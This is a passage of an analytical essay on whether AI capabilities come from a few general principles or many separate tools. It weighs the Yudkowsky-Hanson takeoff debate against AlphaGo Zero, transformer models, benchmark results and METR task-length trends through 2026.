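| Growth beyond the human level | Possibly sudden | Gradual |
| How well designers understand it | Perhaps well enough to show that it is safe | Poorly, because it is a black box too complicated for proofs |

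If intelligence rests on general principles, missing one can hold back every ability at once, and adding it may turn a machine that does very little into one that does a great deal. An AI that grasped the principles could also use them to design a better AI. If intelligence is instead thousands of separate solutions, each discovery adds only a little.

To judge which view was right, Salamon and colleagues looked for signs that simple changes make minds more capable. If intelligence were a list like the Manhattan phone book, where no simple edit to the first half would produce the numbers in the second, a bigger brain would not help without new entries to fill it. Yet brain size correlates with ability among humans, among rats and across species. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because extra tissue might also slightly improve many existing tools. The evidence from human culture was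 mixed. Simple ideas such as the scientific method and markets made whole societies more capable, but so did many particular inventions, such as potato farming and Arabic numerals. AI research had also advanced through both general methods and special tricks. Salamon and colleagues concluded that the evidence "weakly" favoured simple principles, and therefore a fairly abrupt arrival.

The paper contrasted a breakthrough with two alternatives, the slow accumulation of special tricks and the gradual addition of hardware. It gave little attention to the possibility that a simple general method needs more and more hardware to work well. In that case, progress could be gradual even if the principles were simple.

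### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky and Hanson had been debating similar questions since 2008. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve its own design and leave the rest of the world behind within weeks or hours. Hanson expected many AIs and companies to improve together. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the debate, Yudkowsky thought human-level AI needed about ten more insights, while Hanson thought most tools need thousands of small ones.

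In October 2017 Google DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning, and a search used both to explore further ahead. Training then adjusted the network to match the results of the search and the games, which made the next search better. After three days of training, it was stronger than any human player.

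Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of that debate. He argued that it had not needed centuries of human knowledge about Go, and that a simpler design had beaten a more complicated one. Go programs had also gone from far weaker than professionals to far stronger in about two years, without any AI redesigning itself. He conceded that AlphaGo was not a general AI, that he had not predicted its success, and that he had lost money betting against such rapid progress.

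Hanson replied that computer scientists had been finding simple, general tools for decades. Sorting programs and linear regression, a statistical method, also outperform people at many particular tasks. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool and doubted that it was close to the last one needed. Most useful software combines many simple tools, and managing the combination is usually the hard part. He thought AI progress, averaged over all domains, was so slow that reaching the human level might take centuries.

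Two months later DeepMind used nearly the same method to beat the strongest programs at chess and at shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The method clearly worked beyond Go, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. All three games also have fixed rules, no hidden information and a clear result, and a program can learn by playing them millions of times, which isn't possible with running a company or raising a child.

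In the discussion that followed, Bensinger said he expected general reasoning to be a single research target, complicated but distinct, and wrote, "You just get all the capabilities at once". He thought there might not be many useful technologies along the way. He was confident that AI would not reach human level in chemistry without reaching it in mechanical engineering at about the same time. Another participant, who leaned towards Hanson's view, said they would change their mind if long-run data showed AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex.

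### Blue cars, red cars and noughts and crosses

Bensinger's forecast depends on how similar different abilities are. For example, it would be difficult to build a self-driving car that could drive when painted blue but not when painted red, because steering, braking and watching the road are the same whatever the colour. An engineer would have to add something to stop the red car from driving.

The example comes from discussions of AI safety, where people use it to respond to the suggestion that developers should build an AI that knows how to do good things but not bad ones. If helpful and harmful tasks require nearly the same thinking, such an AI would need to learn little more to do harm. At the other extreme, a program can play noughts and crosses perfectly with no prospect of learning anything else. People who disagree about AI mostly disagree about the cases in between, such as whether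 an AI that is superb at engineering must also be close to understanding human psychology.

People who give general intelligence a large role argue that we tend to underestimate how much different abilities share. An ancient Greek who knew nothing about the brain would have seen little in common between captaining a ship and forging a sword. We now know that both require people to correct their movements as they make them and to build long plans out of shorter ones. We may find more connections as we learn more about the brain.

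But people have also overestimated how connected abilities are. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program devoted only to chess would ever beat every human player, and that a program able to do so would have general intelligence. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions per second. Neither Deep Blue nor the program that reached superhuman strength at Go in 2016 had general intelligence.

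### From evolution to engineering

These games show why we can't predict AI progress from human evolution alone. People play chess with abilities that evolved for other purposes, so someone who becomes good at chess must already be good at many other things. Engineers can build a machine that does only one thing. Human brains also had to run on about 20 watts, pass through the birth canal and keep their owners alive at every stage, whereas engineers can fill a warehouse with chips and copy a trained system in minutes.

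People also find designs differently from evolution. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, an online essay, points out that the Wright brothers took ideas from birds but did not breed flying machines over many generations. It predicts that people will write the learning procedure for a general AI and leave the rest to training. A program that recognises trucks has to capture a huge number of details about shape and colour, and it takes little compute to run, so it makes sense to let a computer find it by trial and error. A learning procedure takes a lot of compute to run but rests on a few broad principles, such as expecting things seen before to appear again, so it makes more sense for people to write it.

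On this account, a programmer's code corresponds to the human genome, and training to a lifetime's learning. A simple procedure can therefore produce a system that nobody understands. The 2010 paper had linked simple principles to understandable designs, and black boxes to collections of special cases, but in modern AI a simple procedure produces a black box.

According to the essay, another difference from evolution is that AI developers begin with libraries full of ideas. Early humans had little reason to share ideas if nobody was listening, or to listen if nobody was sharing. The long delay between the first large human brains and the first science is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a machine might become useful once it can learn from people.

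### One kind of system, many abilities

General methods did better over the next decade than Hanson had expected. Most leading AI systems now use the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. OpenAI's language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) were early examples. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo noted that GPT-3 used an almost standard design, competed with specialised programs without extra training for each task, and had improved on GPT-2 largely by being bigger. Its successors write software, solve mathematical problems, translate, and answer questions about law and medicine, though nobody designed a separate system for each task.

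This comes close to the evidence that Hanson's sympathiser asked for in 2017. The basic design stayed fairly simple as the systems became more capable, but the trained networks are complex, with billions of learned connections, some specialised for particular kinds of reasoning. Developers also made many small improvements to data, training and hardware. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* mentions that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. The learning method looks closer to Yudkowsky's picture, although the work of making it useful looks closer to Hanson's.

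Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson described the role of computing power very well, although Hanson came closer. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought that a desktop computer of the time could probably run a mind as capable as a human's if someone knew how to program it. By the review's figures, the computing power used for machine learning doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020, a 65,000-fold increase. This increase was nearly always essential to the improvements in machine learning. Yudkowsky could still be right that better programmers would have needed far less computing power, but nobody has shown this.

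### Uneven progress

AI did not reach human-level results in most domains at around the same time. It should have if one procedure were responsible for every ability and each ability depended on little else. The table shows the best results on four tests at different dates.

| Ability | Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-level mathematics | FrontierMath, Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
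| Working out the rules of unfamiliar games | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| Using ordinary computer programs | OSWorld | 12% (April 2024) | 61% (September 2025) |
| Household chores by simulated robots | BEHAVIOR | – | 26% (2025) |

The mathematics scores come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). They are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the test in between and reduced it from 50 problems to 43. Even so, problems that nearly every system had failed to solve were of little further use as a test 14 months later. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved the top score.

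ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of generality, because players receive no instructions and have to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all its games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the same Astra network scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software for comparing models and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to the model. Better memory management therefore seems to have made a large difference. We would expect this if memory is a faculty that many tasks share, though the features might also happen to suit these games.

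The OSWorld figures are from Tianbao Xie and colleagues, who released the test in 2024, and from Anthropic, which used a revised version for Claude Sonnet 4.5. People completed about 72 per cent of the original tasks. The robotics figure is the winning score in a competition with 50 chores, and it includes credit for partly finished ones. In 2025 the best systems were very good at programming, still worse than people at operating a computer with a mouse, and poor at simulated household chores.

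METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures an AI's ability in a domain by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would take. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR found that this length was an hour or more for many tests of coding and reasoning, but only about two minutes for using a computer by looking at the screen. The length was growing at roughly similar rates in most domains, with the exception of self-driving cars, where it doubled about every 20 months. Abilities can therefore improve at similar rates and still reach the human level years apart.

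Some of the remaining failures are in work without a clear right answer. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026) cites findings that AI failed at more than 95 per cent of remote freelance projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

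Research in mathematics has gone better. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. A developer can automatically reward a model for a correct proof more easily than for choosing a worthwhile question.

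The same difference exists within programming. In 2026 Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported that AI could often complete enormous software projects if the work was easy to check and needed few new ideas. It forecast that, by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time at some projects of this kind that would take people years or decades. The forecast doesn't extend to all software, so "programming" may be too broad a domain for comparing people with machines.

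The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that people who are good at one thing are often good at similar things, but that AI systems can fail at problems very similar to ones they solve. It quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Such failures don't contradict the high correlations between benchmarks, because all the models could share the same surprising weaknesses.

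### Whether progress was sudden

The length of software tasks that AI models can complete has grown rapidly and fairly steadily, according to METR. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, which means it doubled about every five months. A later correction cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, which hardly changes the rate. In 2026, METR estimated a length of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its tasks.

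Steady growth of this kind can look like a sudden leap to someone watching one task. Suppose that an AI's odds of succeeding at any given job double whenever the length of task it can manage half the time doubles. If the job is four times that length, the odds are 1 to 4, so the AI succeeds 20 per cent of the time. Four doublings later the odds are 4 to 1 and it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. At one doubling every five months, that takes 20 months, during which an employer might see the AI go from useless to indispensable.

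Something like this may have happened to Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) recounts that in October 2025 he dismissed AI agents as "slop" and expected them to need another decade. Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. This is one person's reaction rather than a measurement, but it shows that progress along a smooth trend can still take people by surprise.

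HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026) reports that MIT researchers looked for sudden leaps in AI performance on thousands of tasks from across the US economy and found a steady rise instead. MIT FutureTech contrasts this with METR's evidence that models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. Both findings could be true if METR's software tasks are more alike than the tasks in a typical job. In a varied set, some tasks become possible each month, so average performance rises smoothly.

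### How the forecasts have done

| Forecast | Verdict by October 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each domain needs separate work (module-per-domain) | Failed | One kind of network, trained on a broad mixture of text, learned many domains |
| Simple principles would bring human-level AI with little warning (Salamon and colleagues) | Not borne out so far | A fairly simple method came first, then years of visible progress as hardware grew |
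| All capabilities arrive at once, perhaps with few useful technologies beforehand (Bensinger) | Second half failed, first half in doubt | AI was useful and widely sold long before it could match people at everything |
| Companies will share designs and build on one another's improvements (Hanson) | Borne out | Most leading systems use transformers |
| Human-level AI might take centuries at past rates (Hanson) | Looks wrong, but not settled | Progress since 2017 has been much faster than the rate he used |
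| Algorithms matter far more than computing power (Yudkowsky) | Failed as a guide to the period | Both mattered, and the main advances needed far more computing power |
| One AI overtakes the world within weeks by improving itself (Yudkowsky) | Untested | No AI has yet improved itself without people |
| Abilities arrive unevenly, with related ones close together (toolbox) | Borne out | Mathematics and coding came well before household robotics |

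Bensinger could say that his forecast was about the moment when an AI first reasons as generally as a person, and that this moment has not come. The defence is fair, but it makes the forecast hard to test, because AI may surpass people in one domain after another without there ever being such a moment.

The debaters have judged their own predictions differently. In a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky said that systems like GPT-3 had simpler designs and generalised more widely than even he had argued they would. He recalled telling Hanson that people have no "Car Design Cortex", yet design cars. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that a search of the debate's text did not find that claim, although Yudkowsky did say in the debate that human-level AI would work across many domains. When Ngo asked whether he had predicted in advance which abilities would come before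 general AI, Yudkowsky said that nothing especially came to mind.

The review puts Hanson slightly ahead overall. It credits Yudkowsky with seeing that Cyc, a huge database of hand-written facts that Hanson thought promising, would not lead to general AI. It gives Hanson some credit for stressing accumulated human knowledge, since language models depend on human writing. That judgement dates from 2023, before reasoning models became common. Those models also practise on problems with checkable answers, much as AlphaGo Zero practised Go, so Yudkowsky's point about learning without human examples now looks stronger than it did, although the models still begin with human text.

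Hanson's forecast has changed less than AI systems have. In 2019, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* recorded his view that the AI boom at the time did not look different from earlier ones. After the release of ChatGPT, he wrote in *AI risk again* that the world economy would probably enter a transition "in the next few centuries". The transition would last about a decade, and afterwards the economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. He therefore expects very rapid change across the whole economy, not inside one machine.

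*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the AI researcher Paul Christiano as the new leading defender of gradual progress. In 2018 Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. His forecast doesn't require the mind to be a toolbox, because he argues mainly from economics that if a slightly worse AI is also valuable, someone will probably build it first. Someone who thinks the mind is a toolbox could still expect a sudden takeover if a machine could acquire new tools much faster than people can. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, told Wiblin (2026) in July that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but he did not rule it out.

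Most of what has happened in AI is compatible with more than one answer. A single network could do so many things because it learned one general way of reasoning, because it learned a few shared faculties, or because its training text contained examples of thousands of separate skills. Robots may lag behind language models because physical skill needs different mechanisms, or because the internet holds far more writing than recordings of robots doing physical tasks. Test scores may have grown steadily because spending did, whether models rely on one capacity or many. If developers choose which abilities to train, the order in which abilities arrive partly reflects what customers would pay for.

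Epoch AI suggested testing models on a task no developer has prepared for. This test would distinguish better between the answers if each side made its forecast first. A believer in a single mechanism could predict that a model that improves at mathematics and coding will improve by a similar amount at an unfamiliar kind of task. A defender of the toolbox answer could list the task's subtasks and predict success only on those the model has already learned. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to such a test, but its makers have published some of the games, so developers can practise on similar ones.
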